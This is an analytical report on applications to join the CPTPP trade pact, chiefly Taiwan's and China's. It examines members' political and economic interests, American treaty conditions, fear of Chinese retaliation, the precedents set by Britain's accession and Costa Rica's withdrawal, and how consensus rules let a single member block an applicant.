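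### Britain and New Zealand

British ministers generally avoid commenting on individual applicants. Wu counts Britain among Taiwan's supporters, and the House of Commons foreign affairs committee urged the government in 2023 to back Taiwan's entry.

The case for doing so came up again in November 2026, at a closed meeting in Parliament. The meeting's chair, Andrew Yeh, who runs a British think tank called the China Strategic Risks Institute, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that Taiwan's entry would strengthen Britain's supply chains and help its stagnant economy. Taiwan's representative in London, Yao Chin-hsiang, said that members' fear of Chinese coercion was a major obstacle, according to the report carried by Newtalk. He found this ironic because the members had agreed to oppose economic coercion.

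So far Britain has put its effort elsewhere. In July 2026 it asked businesses for evidence about trade with Indonesia, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay, as Business Quarter reports, and it must now run the Philippine talks. These choices follow the members' joint decisions, so they don't show that Britain opposes Taiwan's bid, but they do suggest that its support for Taiwan has taken fairly little effort.

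New Zealand's position is the hardest to determine. It has trade agreements with both China and Taiwan, and it publicly treats applications as a question of whether the applicant meets the agreement's standards. About a quarter of its goods exports go to China. It would probably accept an arrangement the other members had settled, but it seems unlikely to lead a campaign for either applicant.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam

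Singapore has supported China's entry for years, most clearly when Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, visited Beijing in spring 2023. As a small trading state, it wants big economies to follow common rules. It has been much quieter about Taiwan's bid, even though Singapore and Taiwan have a trade agreement. Singapore might well let Taiwan in if China's bid were also advancing, but it would be much less comfortable admitting only one of them.

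Malaysia went further during Xi Jinping's visit in April 2025, when it supported China's bid, described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China's territory and said it would not support calls for Taiwanese independence. None of this legally prevents Malaysia from accepting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, but Malaysia would have a hard time refusing if Beijing asked it to object to Taiwan's bid.

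Vietnam's interests are more mixed than its public statements suggest. Its leaders have said they support China's entry if China meets the standards and follows the procedure, which commits them to little. Vietnamese factories now sell shoes and clothes in Canada and Mexico with a tariff advantage over Chinese rivals, and they would lose it if China joined. Vietnam also has a bitter territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. It may be content to support the bid in public and let Japan block it.

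Vietnam could have a similar private reason to favor Taiwan, because Taiwanese companies are among its largest foreign investors. But Vietnam buys well over a third of its imports from China, including much of the cloth and many of the components its factories use. When Vietnam took the chair for 2026, Taipei urged it to handle Taiwan's application fairly, without result.

According to 三立新聞網, Tsuyoshi Kawase of Sophia University in Tokyo thinks that some Southeast Asian members with close economic ties to China may fear its reaction, which makes it especially difficult for Taiwan to join before China. If he is right, these members may object mainly to the order of entry, and Taiwan's prospects would improve if China's did. But Taipei fears a Chinese veto if China joins first.

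### What the members would gain

Members would gain far more income from China's entry than from Taiwan's, at least in the standard models. The best-known estimates are still those of the Peterson Institute's Petri and Plummer, whose earlier study with two co-authors covers a larger group that includes Taiwan:

| Study | Who belongs | Yearly gain to world income by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Petri, Plummer, Urata and Zhai (2017) | The eleven original members | $147 billion |
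| Petri, Plummer, Urata and Zhai (2017) | The eleven plus Indonesia, the Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand | $449 billion |
| Petri and Plummer (2019) | The eleven plus China | $632 billion |

These studies use a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for every major economy and industry. The economists first project the world economy to 2030 without the agreement. They then cut tariffs and other trade costs among the members, let prices and production adjust, and compare incomes with and without the agreement. To decide how far the other trade costs should fall, they score each chapter of the agreement by how much it liberalises trade.

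China's entry would add $485 billion a year in this comparison. China itself would get about $300 billion of the total gain from an agreement that includes it, which leaves somewhat less than $200 billion of the increase for everyone else.

The 2017 study has no separate scenario for Taiwan. Adding all five economies raises the gain by $302 billion, and Taiwan then produced about a seventh of their combined output, so its proportional share would be a little over $40 billion a year. This estimate is crude because the five would also trade with one another, and because Taiwan has so few trade agreements that its entry might be worth more than its size implies. Even so, it suggests that China's entry would be worth roughly ten times as much as Taiwan's.

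That ratio would be a strong argument for China if the members believed the model's assumptions. Several of them look doubtful:

- **Compliance.** If Chinese state banks kept lending cheaply to state companies, members would open their markets and get much less in return than the model assumes.
- **Dates.** The authors wrote before RCEP took effect in 2022. China and most members have already collected some of the gain through that agreement.
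- **Losers.** The model largely assumes that workers who lose their jobs find others. A Mexican textile worker may not, and a total for world income says nothing about who bears the cost.
- **Dependence.** More exports to China count as a pure benefit, though they also give Beijing more to threaten.

The models also put no price on China's veto over later rule changes, which could cost the others a good deal over the decades.

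For Taiwan, the most important omission is retaliation. If the members shared half of the $40 billion, each would gain less than $2 billion a year on average, with the bigger economies getting most of it. China's restrictions on Australia hit exports worth some US$14 billion a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because exporters often found other buyers and lost much less than the full value of their sales. But a trade minister could still reasonably decide that admitting Taiwan wasn't worth the risk of retaliation.

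### American conditions

Members also have to consider the United States. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports there in 2024, and Mexico more than four fifths. Both belong to the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, whose Article 32.10 covers trade agreements with a "non-market country".

The article covers any country if, when the three governments signed the agreement in November 2018, at least one of them treated it as a non-market economy under its own trade-remedy law (the law on anti-dumping and similar duties) and none of them had signed a free trade agreement with it. China meets both conditions. Vietnam isn't covered, although the United States classes it as a non-market economy, because Canada and Mexico had signed the CPTPP with it eight months earlier. Taiwan isn't covered either, because the United States treats it as a market economy.

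If Canada wanted a trade agreement with China, it would have to do the following:

1. Tell the United States and Mexico at least three months before starting negotiations.
2. Let them review the full text at least 30 days before signing.
3. Accept that, if it went ahead, the other two could end the three-way agreement on six months' notice and keep a two-way version between themselves.

The last step adds less legally than people tend to think, because any of the three can already leave the agreement on six months' notice, for any reason. The article mostly serves as a warning about what would provoke the United States to leave.

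Canada takes the warning seriously. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to let in a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, in return for China cutting its duties on Canadian canola. Donald Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Carney answered that Canada respected its commitments on non-market economies and did not intend to seek a free trade agreement with China. After that reaction to a car quota, Canada would be taking a large political risk if it approved a working group on China's bid.

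Canada and Mexico might be able to get round the article if the members copied the ratification workaround they used for Britain. The two countries could let the others go ahead, decline to ratify, and argue that they had no agreement with China. A lawyer might accept that argument, but it is hard to imagine Trump accepting it, since both countries would have had to let China's bid through first.

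The three governments were due to review their agreement on 1 July 2026. The article was apparently still in place afterwards, because the Library of Parliament warned in late August that the agreement could end if a party made a trade agreement with a non-market economy. Even a failed review would not remove the article quickly, because the agreement would run until 2036, with yearly reviews, unless one of them withdrew.

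Washington has since written a similar condition into a deal it signed with **Malaysia** in October 2025. If Malaysia makes a new bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement that endangers essential American interests, the two sides must consult. If that fails, the United States may end the deal and bring back its higher tariff. China's commerce ministry expressed grave concern about the deal a month after the signing.

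Chinese entry into the CPTPP might not count, because Malaysia would be accepting a new member into an existing group agreement, and it already trades with China under other such agreements. But the United States would decide for itself whether its essential interests were in danger, so Malaysia couldn't rely on that argument.

The Malaysian deal's future became unclear in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Malaysia had bargained over. Trump has since turned to other legal powers to impose tariffs. Those he announced just before the Hanoi meeting cover Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, among others, and AsiaOne reports that he capped them at the lower rates in trade deals completed or under negotiation. A member with such a deal could lose its lower rate by annoying Washington, even if the deal doesn't mention China.

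American pressure works almost entirely against China's bid. It does little to help Taiwan directly, because the United States has no seat on the CPTPP Commission and has shown no interest in using its influence there. Trump's tariffs may even hurt Taiwan's bid slightly by making members more eager to protect their exports to China.

### The fear of Chinese retaliation

Members depend on the Chinese market to very different degrees. In 2024 China bought roughly a third or more of the goods exports of Australia, Chile and Peru, and about a sixth of Japan's. It bought around 15 per cent of Vietnam's and a little over a tenth of Malaysia's and Singapore's. It bought about 4 per cent of Canada's and less than 2 per cent of Mexico's.

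The consensus rule makes these differences more important. If the members voted by majority, a government that feared Beijing could vote against Taiwan, be outvoted, and blame the others. Under consensus, every member present that doesn't object helps to admit Taiwan, and Beijing could hold each of them responsible. Beijing also needs to frighten only one of the twelve members to block Taiwan, and it can choose the one with the most to lose.

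Members fear Chinese retaliation of the kind Lithuania faced. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name rather than the usual "Taipei". Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods, and Lithuania's exports to China collapsed within months. China had been taking only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, but it also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, which threatened far more trade. The European Union brought a case at the WTO in January 2022, suspended it two years later and then let it lapse.

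Beijing complained about Britain's 2023 trade partnership with Taiwan but did not impose comparable sanctions, and it did not visibly retaliate against New Zealand or Singapore for their 2013 agreements with Taiwan. China seems to react most strongly when it thinks a government is treating Taiwan as a state. CPTPP membership would be an intermediate case, since Taiwan would join under its WTO name but as a full member.

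Members may therefore well be overestimating the danger of Chinese retaliation. China wants to join the agreement itself, and punishing several members at once would further weaken its case. But a minister who misjudges the risk will have to answer to angry farmers and miners at home, and Taiwan can't compensate them. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep Taiwan out even if China would not have retaliated.

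### Joint steps against economic coercion

The members could reduce this fear by promising to help one another, and they have moved slowly in that direction. In June 2023 five governments that now belong to the CPTPP (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand) joined the United States in a declaration against trade-related economic coercion. No Southeast Asian or Latin American member signed.

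By November 2025 all twelve members were using similar language. In the Melbourne statement, their ministers expressed a "strong interest to work collaboratively" to deter coercion and limit its risks. Malaysia and Vietnam accepted this too, which was probably easier because the statement named no culprit.

In March 2026 the members met with the European Union in Cameroon. DFAT's *2026 CPTPP-EU Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026) records both sides' concerns about coercion that exploits economic dependence and about market-distorting practices that lead to excess capacity. They promised to cooperate more on diversifying trade and making supply chains more resilient, but did not commit to a joint response if a third country restricted a member's exports.

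The members have been more practical about tariff evasion. At a meeting in June 2026, they set up a working group of experts on customs and rules of origin, the tests that decide which country a product comes from. Their statement from the meeting mentions illegal transshipment, in which exporters send goods through another country to hide where they were made. The statement doesn't name China either, but Chinese exporters have the strongest incentive to do this because so many governments have raised tariffs on their goods.

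Ministers meeting in Hanoi on 27 November 2026 agreed to create a cooperation platform, the first CPTPP body devoted to economic coercion. Tuoi Tre News reports the decision along with the three new working groups, but doesn't describe the platform's powers. The G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Japan, Canada and Britain, created a similarly named platform in May 2023. G7 members use it to share information, consult one another and coordinate responses, but it hasn't kept China from restricting their trade.

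The European Union has a stronger tool, a law in force since December 2023 that lets it answer coercion with tariffs or limits on access to its market. The EU can do this because it has a single trade policy, whereas each CPTPP member runs its own. Any CPTPP countermeasure would therefore have to come from individual governments willing to risk a second round of Chinese restrictions.

To change how members weigh Taiwan's bid, the platform would have to offer those afraid of Beijing reliable help, such as quick joint legal action or assistance in finding other buyers for blocked goods. Australia's exporters mostly had to find those buyers themselves. Members could organise such help without all twelve taking part. But any action in the name of the whole agreement would presumably need consensus, and the members most worried about Beijing could object to that too.

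## How have other applicants fared under the same rules?

Eleven governments have formally asked to join the CPTPP since 2021, and the members have set up working groups for six of them. For the other five, the table shows the number of days from the request to 5 December 2026.

| Applicant | Formal request | Working group set up | Days between | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 February 2021 | 2 June 2021 | 121 | Member since 15 December 2024 |
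| China | 16 September 2021 | None | 1,906 so far | Waiting |
| Taiwan | 22 September 2021 | None | 1,900 so far | Waiting |
| Ecuador | 17 December 2021 | None | 1,814 so far | Waiting |
| Costa Rica | 10 August 2022 | 28 November 2024 | 841 | Withdrew in October 2026, after finishing its talks |
| Uruguay | 1 December 2022 | 21 November 2025 | 1,086 | Negotiating |
| Ukraine | 5 May 2023 | None | 1,310 so far | Waiting |
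| Indonesia | 25 September 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 793 | Working group just set up |
| Philippines | August 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 453 to 483 | Working group just set up |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 August 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 462 | Working group just set up |
| Argentina | 3 June 2026 | None | 185 so far | Waiting |

The request dates come from Canada's Library of Parliament, which notes that the exact day of the Philippine request isn't public. CPTPP documents confirm both British dates, both Uruguayan dates and the date of Costa Rica's working group. The Hanoi date comes from press reports. Argentina is the least certain entry because La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse*, which draws on official websites, lists eight active applicants in late November 2026 and leaves Argentina out.

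The table is a little unfair to the members, because they were busy with Britain until July 2023 and took on no other applicant. Measured from the day they approved Britain's terms, Costa Rica's wait was 501 days and Uruguay's was 859. China, Taiwan, Ecuador and Ukraine have now waited 1,238 days. The United Arab Emirates applied two years after Britain's terms were approved and waited 462 days from its application.

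### Britain, the first test

Britain had sounded out the members informally since July 2018, before the agreement was in force. After its formal request, they took four months to set up a working group. The Auckland Principles did not exist yet, and the members asked for very little proof before setting up the group. According to the CPTPP's *Report of the Accession Working Group for the United Kingdom* (2023), they noted Britain's history of supporting trade rules, its experience with high-standard agreements, and its stated intention to comply. They also thought that opening talks would send a strong signal in favour of free trade.

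Members checked Britain's bid in detail only after they had set up the working group. Britain's first written answers date from July 2021, seven weeks later. Japan chaired the group, with Australia and Singapore as vice-chairs, and the members created 23 expert groups to go through the agreement chapter by chapter.

The working group held its first meeting on 28 and 29 September 2021, but the members did not declare it over until 18 February 2022. Britain submitted its market access offers on 3 and 18 March, just within the 30-day deadline if it ran from the February date. The members closed the meeting by consensus, so in practice any one of them could have delayed Britain at this stage too.

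In February 2022 the members were satisfied "in principle" that Britain could comply with most of the rules. They had finished reviewing the rules on labour, competition policy and public contracts. Digital trade, food safety, investment and state-owned enterprises took another 13 months, alongside talks on market access. Britain has few state-owned enterprises and asked for no exceptions for particular ones. The members still questioned it at length about its list of them and about companies owned below the national level, so China could expect a much longer examination.

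Britain had to make some changes at home. It promised to amend its law on geographical indications, which are protected regional names such as Stilton. It began giving importers advance rulings on how customs would value their goods, and it agreed to update its guidance on fishing subsidies.

Britain didn't have to comply with every rule, though. The CPTPP requires a grace period for patents, so that inventors who publish an invention still have a year to apply for a patent. Britain couldn't offer one because it belongs to the European Patent Convention, which has stricter rules. The members agreed that the article would not apply to Britain until European governments changed the convention. In return, Britain promised to argue for the change and to report every year on its efforts.

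The members also wrote special clauses for Northern Ireland's trading arrangements, for a conflict between the annex on wine and spirits and Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, and for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. They worked around these legal difficulties because they wanted Britain to join.

### How the members judged Britain's offers

Britain's tariff negotiations are the best available evidence of what "highest standard" means in practice. Britain made an offer, the members asked for more, and Britain made a better one. The members held back their own tariff offers until they thought Britain's was good enough.

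According to the CPTPP working group's report, the expert group would call the British offer good enough only when every member was satisfied with its own bilateral deal. The benchmark is therefore partly circular, because an offer is of the highest standard if all the members accept it. This meant each member could press for what its own exporters wanted. Malaysia, for example, wanted better terms for its palm oil, and Britain agreed to remove the tariff despite objections from environmental groups.

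The members also gave way on some points. Britain wanted to charge different members different tariffs on significantly more products than the members had done among themselves. The members were concerned about this but eventually accepted it, partly because the rest of the offer was good. With limited exceptions, they also gave Britain all the tariff cuts they had made to date, so its exporters did not have to start from the first year of each phase-out.

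It is less clear how far this binds the members in later cases. The members noted in the report that future accessions would need "unique considerations" on the timing of tariff cuts, so a later applicant can't assume it will catch up at once as Britain did. They also discussed how newcomers should share existing import quotas, but recorded no general answer.

Britain's accession protocol helps clarify what "existing rules" means. Under its first article, Britain joined the agreement as amended on the day it became a member, rather than as it stood when Britain applied. The same wording in a later protocol would confirm that applicants who wait a long time can face stricter requirements.

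Chinese negotiators could cite the patent clause as proof that members will excuse an applicant from a rule, but it is a fairly weak precedent for what China would need. The clause covers one article, which Britain could not satisfy without the cooperation of other European governments, and it does the members little harm. An exemption for state bank lending would harm them much more, and China could end that lending on its own.

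Britain and the CPTPP ministers signed the accession protocol on 16 July 2023. The Commission gave Britain 12 months to accept the terms, twice the usual period. The agreement took effect between Britain and eight of the members on 15 December 2024, and with Australia nine days later. Canada was the last member to follow, on 1 September 2026, which gave Britain full access to the bloc, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *UK secures full access to £13 trillion CPTPP trading bloc* (2026). The whole process took more than five and a half years. Global Affairs Canada's *United Kingdom’s Accession to the CPTPP* (2026) describes Britain as the first economy to complete it, and no other has done so since.

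### Costa Rica finishes its talks and then walks away

Costa Rica was the first applicant to get a working group after the members wrote the Auckland Principles. In the CPTPP's *Vancouver Statement on the occasion of the eighth Commission Meeting* (2024), ministers said that they had considered the three Principles, but they didn't explain how Costa Rica met them. They also argued that Costa Rica's membership would support the members' "mutual interests" and "common values", promote market-oriented principles and help to counter protectionism.

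Peru chaired Costa Rica's accession group, with Canada and New Zealand as vice-chairs. The group reached a substantial conclusion in May 2026 after about 18 months, compared with 22 months for Britain's group. The members found that Costa Rica satisfied both benchmarks, which shows that a middle-income country can meet the standard in a reasonable time once the members let it start talks.

Laura Fernández became president of Costa Rica a few days after the talks ended. On 28 October 2026, with the signing planned for November, she announced that the country was withdrawing. She also dismissed the lead negotiator, according to *Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse* (Urías, 2026).

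The government's main reason was that membership would bring few benefits, because existing trade agreements already covered nearly all of Costa Rica's exports. Some also warned that nobody had studied the effects properly. Farmers' organisations had estimated that competition from Australia could endanger about 7,000 sugar cane growers and 10,000 cattle farms. They also said that New Zealand's dairy exporters threatened some 27,000 farms, and that Malaysian palm oil threatened about 3,000 families that grow oil palm. Urías points out that these were projections by opponents of the deal and that no one had yet lost anything.

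The two arguments support each other. Costa Rica already had trade agreements with six members, including Canada, Mexico and Britain. Membership would have opened other markets, including Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia, but those three were home to the competitors its farmers feared. A government could reasonably conclude that the farmers had more to lose than its exporters had to gain.

But the lack of benefits alone isn't a very convincing explanation for the withdrawal. Costa Rica had most of the same trade agreements when it applied in 2022, and its negotiators knew about them throughout. No opposition party had taken power either, since Fernández was the previous president's chosen successor. The farm lobby was probably decisive, as the deal came close enough to signing for its costs to become concrete. Ministers could still have decided on the merits that their predecessors had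 been too optimistic, and the dismissal suggests that people inside the government disagreed about it.

The members had done nothing to cause this, but their negotiators, already in short supply, lost a year and a half of work on an applicant that had looked like one of the easiest.

### How the members chose four applicants in Melbourne

When the members met in Melbourne on 21 November 2025, they had eight membership requests on which they had not yet opened talks. They chose Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia as being in line with the Auckland Principles, and did not choose China, Taiwan, Ecuador or Ukraine.

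Only part of the preparation for this decision is public. By July 2023, ministers had begun gathering information on the applicants at the time, which included Uruguay but none of the other three. In Vancouver, a year before Melbourne, they told their senior officials to discuss how to move forward on accessions in a way that "reflects all our interests" and maintains high standards. In Melbourne, they repeated the phrase about interests, which isn't one of the three Principles and plainly gives members room to consider which newcomers would suit them.

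The members approved the United Arab Emirates only 91 days after it applied, and the Philippines at most 112 days after. Officials may have studied both countries during informal talks, as they had with Britain. But the members had held Ecuador's request for nearly four years and Taiwan's for slightly longer without announcing a result.

The members took up the oldest of the four requests first, setting up a working group for Uruguay in Melbourne. Under the CPTPP's *Decision by the Commission of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement* (2025), Uruguay isn't a member of the group and attends when the group invites it. Chile chairs the group, and the technical talks began in 2026.

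Uruguay also faced objections from its neighbours. It belongs to Mercosur, a South American customs union whose members are supposed to negotiate tariff agreements together. When Uruguay was about to apply in 2022, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay warned that they might take measures to protect their interests. The CPTPP members eventually opened talks with Uruguay anyway. Argentina has since changed governments and, according to the Library of Parliament, has also applied to join the CPTPP.

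### What evidence of readiness is there?

The Melbourne statement gives the members' finding on the four applicants but no evidence for it. Ministers did not say which laws they had examined, what each country still had to change or how they had judged its trade record. Outsiders have to judge the applicants largely by their laws and trade disputes, and on that basis all four have some obvious gaps.

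The United Arab Emirates does not allow trade unions, while China has one official union organisation, so the Emirates may be even further than China from meeting the labour chapter's requirements on freedom of association. The Emirates' governments also own large companies that compete abroad, including airlines, port operators and oil producers. Chapter 17 allows state ownership, but the members would have to examine closely how those companies are funded.

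Indonesia's record on trade commitments is mixed. In 2017 New Zealand won a WTO case against Indonesia's restrictions on food imports, including beef, and Indonesia took a long time to change them. In 2022 a WTO panel ruled against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed to the WTO's appeals court, which can no longer hear cases, so the ruling has never taken effect.

There are doubts inside Indonesia as well. The Jakarta Post's October editorial, *Just another FTA* (2026), warned of worsening corruption and regulatory chaos. It argued that unless the government tackled both, membership would bring diplomatic prestige but no real economic gains.

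The obstacles in the Philippines and Uruguay look smaller. The Philippine constitution limits foreign ownership of land and some utilities, but the country could probably list these limits as exceptions if the members agreed. Uruguay has state monopolies in fuel refining and fixed-line telephones, but its economy is small and the monopolies do little business abroad.

None of these gaps disqualifies an applicant, because applicants may change their laws during the talks. But the gaps make it hard to believe that the members put the four ahead of Taiwan because the four were better prepared.

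Even a completed accession gives outsiders limited evidence. The CPTPP working group's report on Britain covers most chapters in only a paragraph or two, often with little more than a statement that the experts finished after several rounds of written questions. It doesn't include the questions or the answers. Readers can see which issues took longest and what special terms Britain got, but they can't check the members' judgment that everything else complied.

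### Preparatory discussions and the Hanoi decisions

Until June 2026, applicants went directly from waiting to having a working group, as Britain, Costa Rica and Uruguay did. For Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, the members added preparatory discussions before the working group stage. The CPTPP ministers told their senior officials to hold these discussions and report back, but published no agenda, deadline or criteria for passing.

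Indonesian officials have given the clearest account of what the new step involved. The members used an indicative checklist to see how well each applicant's laws matched the agreement. Indonesia's government asked all its ministries to help with the answers, which covered customs, public contracts, state-owned enterprises, digital trade, labour and other subjects. Edi Prio Pambudi, a senior official in the economic coordinating ministry, said the discussions let Indonesia explain its policies, get feedback and find areas that needed strengthening, according to Antara News' *Indonesia maps regulatory readiness for CPTPP accession* (2026).

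Indonesia lobbied individual members at the same time. Antara News' *Airlangga seeks Mexico's support for Indonesia's CPTPP accession* (2026) reports that Indonesia's coordinating economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, asked Mexico for support in July. Lobbying Mexico made sense because the tariffs it had raised in January also hit Indonesian goods, which gave Mexico a reason to object to Indonesia's accession.

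Indonesia submitted its completed checklist on 13 November 2026, and the members set up its working group 14 days later. Two weeks is too short for twelve governments to examine a country's laws in much depth, though they may have seen drafts or discussed the answers earlier. Hartarto described the checklist as an initial overview. Antara News' *Indonesia secures entry into CPTPP accession process* (2026) reports that his government still has to identify the gaps in its regulations and decide how to close them. Taiwan had finished that work by 2020. Hartarto hopes to complete Indonesia's accession within two years, which would be roughly Britain's pace.

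In Hanoi, the members chose Australia to chair the accession talks with Indonesia, New Zealand those with the United Arab Emirates, and Britain those with the Philippines, Business Quarter reports. Britain stands to gain from its talks because it has no free trade agreement with the Philippines yet. Uruguay's talks are still under way, so the members now have four sets of negotiations to staff at once, up from a previous maximum of two. They can evidently find more negotiators than they used to, so a staff shortage is a weaker explanation for the applications they have not taken up.

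There is a good case for the new step because it gives the members some written evidence before they commit themselves, which they didn't have when they opened talks with Britain. This partly addresses Deborah Elms's complaint that they judge applicants before they have the facts. However, her proposed Dialogue Group would have been open to every applicant, and the members invited only three to these discussions. Taiwan could fill in a checklist now, but the members haven't agreed to discuss its answers in any forum.

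### Why Ecuador and Ukraine still wait

The members have also left applicants other than China and Taiwan waiting, so the dispute across the Taiwan Strait can't explain every delay. Neither the Melbourne statement nor the June 2026 statement names Ecuador or Ukraine.

Ecuador's bid faces a legal problem and a diplomatic one. The CPTPP allows foreign investors to take a government to international arbitration, which Ecuador's constitution largely forbids. In April 2024 about 65 per cent of Ecuadorian voters rejected a proposal to lift the ban. Side letters might solve this, since New Zealand and several other members have used them to agree not to apply the arbitration rules between themselves. But every member would have to accept such an arrangement.

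Mexico may be less willing than most to do so. Also in April 2024, Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president who had taken refuge there, and Mexico broke off diplomatic relations. The following February, Ecuador's president announced a 27 per cent tariff on Mexican goods. Mexico hasn't needed to say publicly that it opposes Ecuador's bid. The quarrel has probably contributed to the delay, though there may be other reasons.

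Ukraine's war with Russia obviously complicates its bid. The government needs emergency powers over trade and labour that would be hard to reconcile with some of the rules, and members would have to decide how the agreement applied to Russian-occupied territory. They could probably write a clause for that, as they did for Britain's islands. Some Asian members on good terms with Moscow might prefer not to discuss it.

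Ukraine's plans to join the European Union may matter more in the long run. EU countries have a common trade policy, so Ukraine would have to give up its place in the CPTPP when it joined the EU. Members could spend two years negotiating with Kyiv and another year or more ratifying the result, only to see Ukraine leave. That gives them a practical reason to wait, whether or not Ukraine could meet the standard.

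## Do the members decide on standards or on politics?

Members seem to decide on political grounds which applicants get to negotiate, while standards matter much more once talks have begun. Britain and Costa Rica both went through long reviews of their laws. But an applicant reaches that review only if no member objects, and a member can object for any reason, including a political one, even if the applicant meets the written standards.

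Taiwan's government holds this view most firmly. Francois Wu, its deputy foreign minister, compared the problem with diplomatic recognition. He told legislators that Taiwan also meets the requirements of a sovereign state, but not all countries recognise it, according to the Taipei Times. Tsuyoshi Kawase, the Tokyo trade lawyer, agrees that the obstacle is political. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues more generally in *Who Joins the Club* (2025) that international organisations choose members less for their technical qualifications than for their strategic alignment.

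Officially, the members decide by the standards. In the Melbourne statement of November 2025, they promised to expand the agreement under the Auckland Principles and called "rigorous assessment" of applicants' compliance essential. According to Tuoi Tre News, the official explanation of the Hanoi decisions a year later was that the members wanted to expand while keeping standards high. Neither explanation mentions Beijing's objection to Taiwan.

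Two Canadian analysts, Hugh Stephens and Jeff Kucharski, wrote for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada in early 2024 that they expected politics to keep playing a role in accession decisions, but thought it shouldn't.

### Testing the claim

Any decision is easy to explain as politics after the fact, so the claim that the members decide on politics is useful only if it predicts something we would not expect if they decided on standards.

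| If standards decide | If politics decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better-prepared applicants get working groups first | Uncontroversial applicants get them first | Indonesia got one while it still had to identify the gaps in its laws. Taiwan had done that by 2020 and has none. |
| Members explain what an applicant must fix | Members give no reasons | The joint statements give no reasons for passing over China, Taiwan, Ecuador or Ukraine. |
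| Legal reform moves a bid forward | Reform alone makes little difference | Taiwan amended its laws and lifted its ban on Japanese food, and still has no working group. |

The lack of public reasons is the weakest evidence that members decide on politics, because diplomats avoid criticising other governments in public whatever they think of their laws. The order in which applicants advanced is much harder to reconcile with the official account that members decide on standards.

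China's long wait to join the CPTPP doesn't show whether members decide on standards or on politics, because either concern could explain it. Walsh observes in *Taiwan’s dual challenges in joining the CPTPP* that sceptics have mostly asked whether China could comply with the agreement, while for Taiwan they have seen geopolitics as the main obstacle. But China faces political obstacles too. A member that cared only about the rules would worry about Chinese state banks and trade unions, and one that cared only about politics would worry about Chinese coercion or American anger. Outsiders would learn more if China made the main reforms and the members still refused to talk.

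If the members decided on standards alone, Taiwan should be near the front of the queue. It is near the back, as expected if Beijing's objection counts. This is fairly strong evidence that politics can hold back an application, though the members may know of problems in Taiwan's laws that they haven't made public. The claim would be weaker if the members published a finding that Taiwan fails a requirement that the successful applicants met, or if they gave Taiwan a working group while Beijing still objected.

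### The circular criterion

The third Auckland Principle was at first a reminder of how the members make decisions, not a test for applicants. By May 2024 it was something an economy must "satisfy". In the statement that DFAT published, it reads "recognition that decisions are dependent on the consensus of the CPTPP Membership".

Taken literally, this asks almost nothing of an applicant, so it can't explain why the members left anyone off the Melbourne list.

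Many people read the third criterion as requiring consensus itself. The Taipei Times gave it as "consensus among members", and Deborah Elms's version, which asks whether an applicant is likely to achieve consensus, is close to that. Read this way, the rule is circular. Taiwan needs consensus to get a working group, the members say they give working groups to applicants that satisfy the Principles, and Taiwan can't satisfy the Principles without consensus. A member that objects to Taiwan for purely political reasons makes it fail the criteria, and can then truthfully say that Taiwan doesn't meet them.

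The literal reading still has part of this problem, because the members also decide by consensus which applicants are "in line with" the Principles. If eleven members thought Taiwan belonged on the list and one objected, Taiwan would be left off. Outsiders can therefore infer that no member objected to the four applicants on the list, but not that the others fell short of the Principles.

The best evidence that an applicant complies emerges only in a working group, which any one member can prevent from forming. A member could therefore block Taiwan's working group and then say that nobody has shown that Taiwan complies.

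Taiwan can still give members some evidence. *Decision by the Commission of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific* (2019) encourages applicants to consult each member beforehand. A Taiwanese official told reporters that Canada, as chair in 2024, had mentioned that individual members could hold pre-accession meetings with applicants. Taipei can use such meetings to answer questions about its laws, but they don't count as negotiations, so members can't test what Taiwan would offer on rice or chicken.

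### The arithmetic of twelve vetoes

Members can easily fail to agree on an applicant even when each is very likely to accept it. If each of the twelve members had a 95 per cent chance of accepting an applicant, and they decided independently, the chance that none would object would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 per cent.

The 95 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it and on the independence of the members:

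| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Each member accepts with probability 99% | 89% |
| Each accepts with probability 95% | 54% |
| Each accepts with probability 90% | 28% |
| 95%, but five members always decide alike | 66% |
| 95%, but all twelve always decide alike | 95% |
| 95%, with four decisions in a row and fresh choices each time | 9% |
| 95%, but it takes two objections to block | 88% |

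The row with four decisions matters because the procedure requires consensus at four points, from starting the process to approving the terms. But a government that agreed to start talks will usually agree to the later steps, so the true figure should be between 9 and 54 per cent, and probably closer to 54.

Repeated votes can also help an applicant, because the members can return to a request they have not agreed on. Between November 2024 and November 2026 the members chose applicants to advance at four meetings. If Taiwan's bid had come up at each meeting with an independent 54 per cent chance of success, the chance of it failing all four times would have been about 4 per cent. Outsiders don't know whether anyone raised the bid at those meetings. If someone did, either some members are much less than 95 per cent likely to agree or the same government objects every time.

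Taiwan's problem is probably better described as one of correlated interests among members. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) lists Peru, Malaysia, Brunei, Vietnam and Singapore as members that have publicly supported China's bid to varying degrees and hesitated over Taiwan's. Suppose each of these five has a 30 per cent chance of accepting Taiwan, and each of the other seven a 95 per cent chance. If all twelve decide independently, Taiwan's chance of unanimous approval is about 0.2 per cent. If the five share a single worry about Beijing, and so accept or refuse together, it is about 21 per cent.

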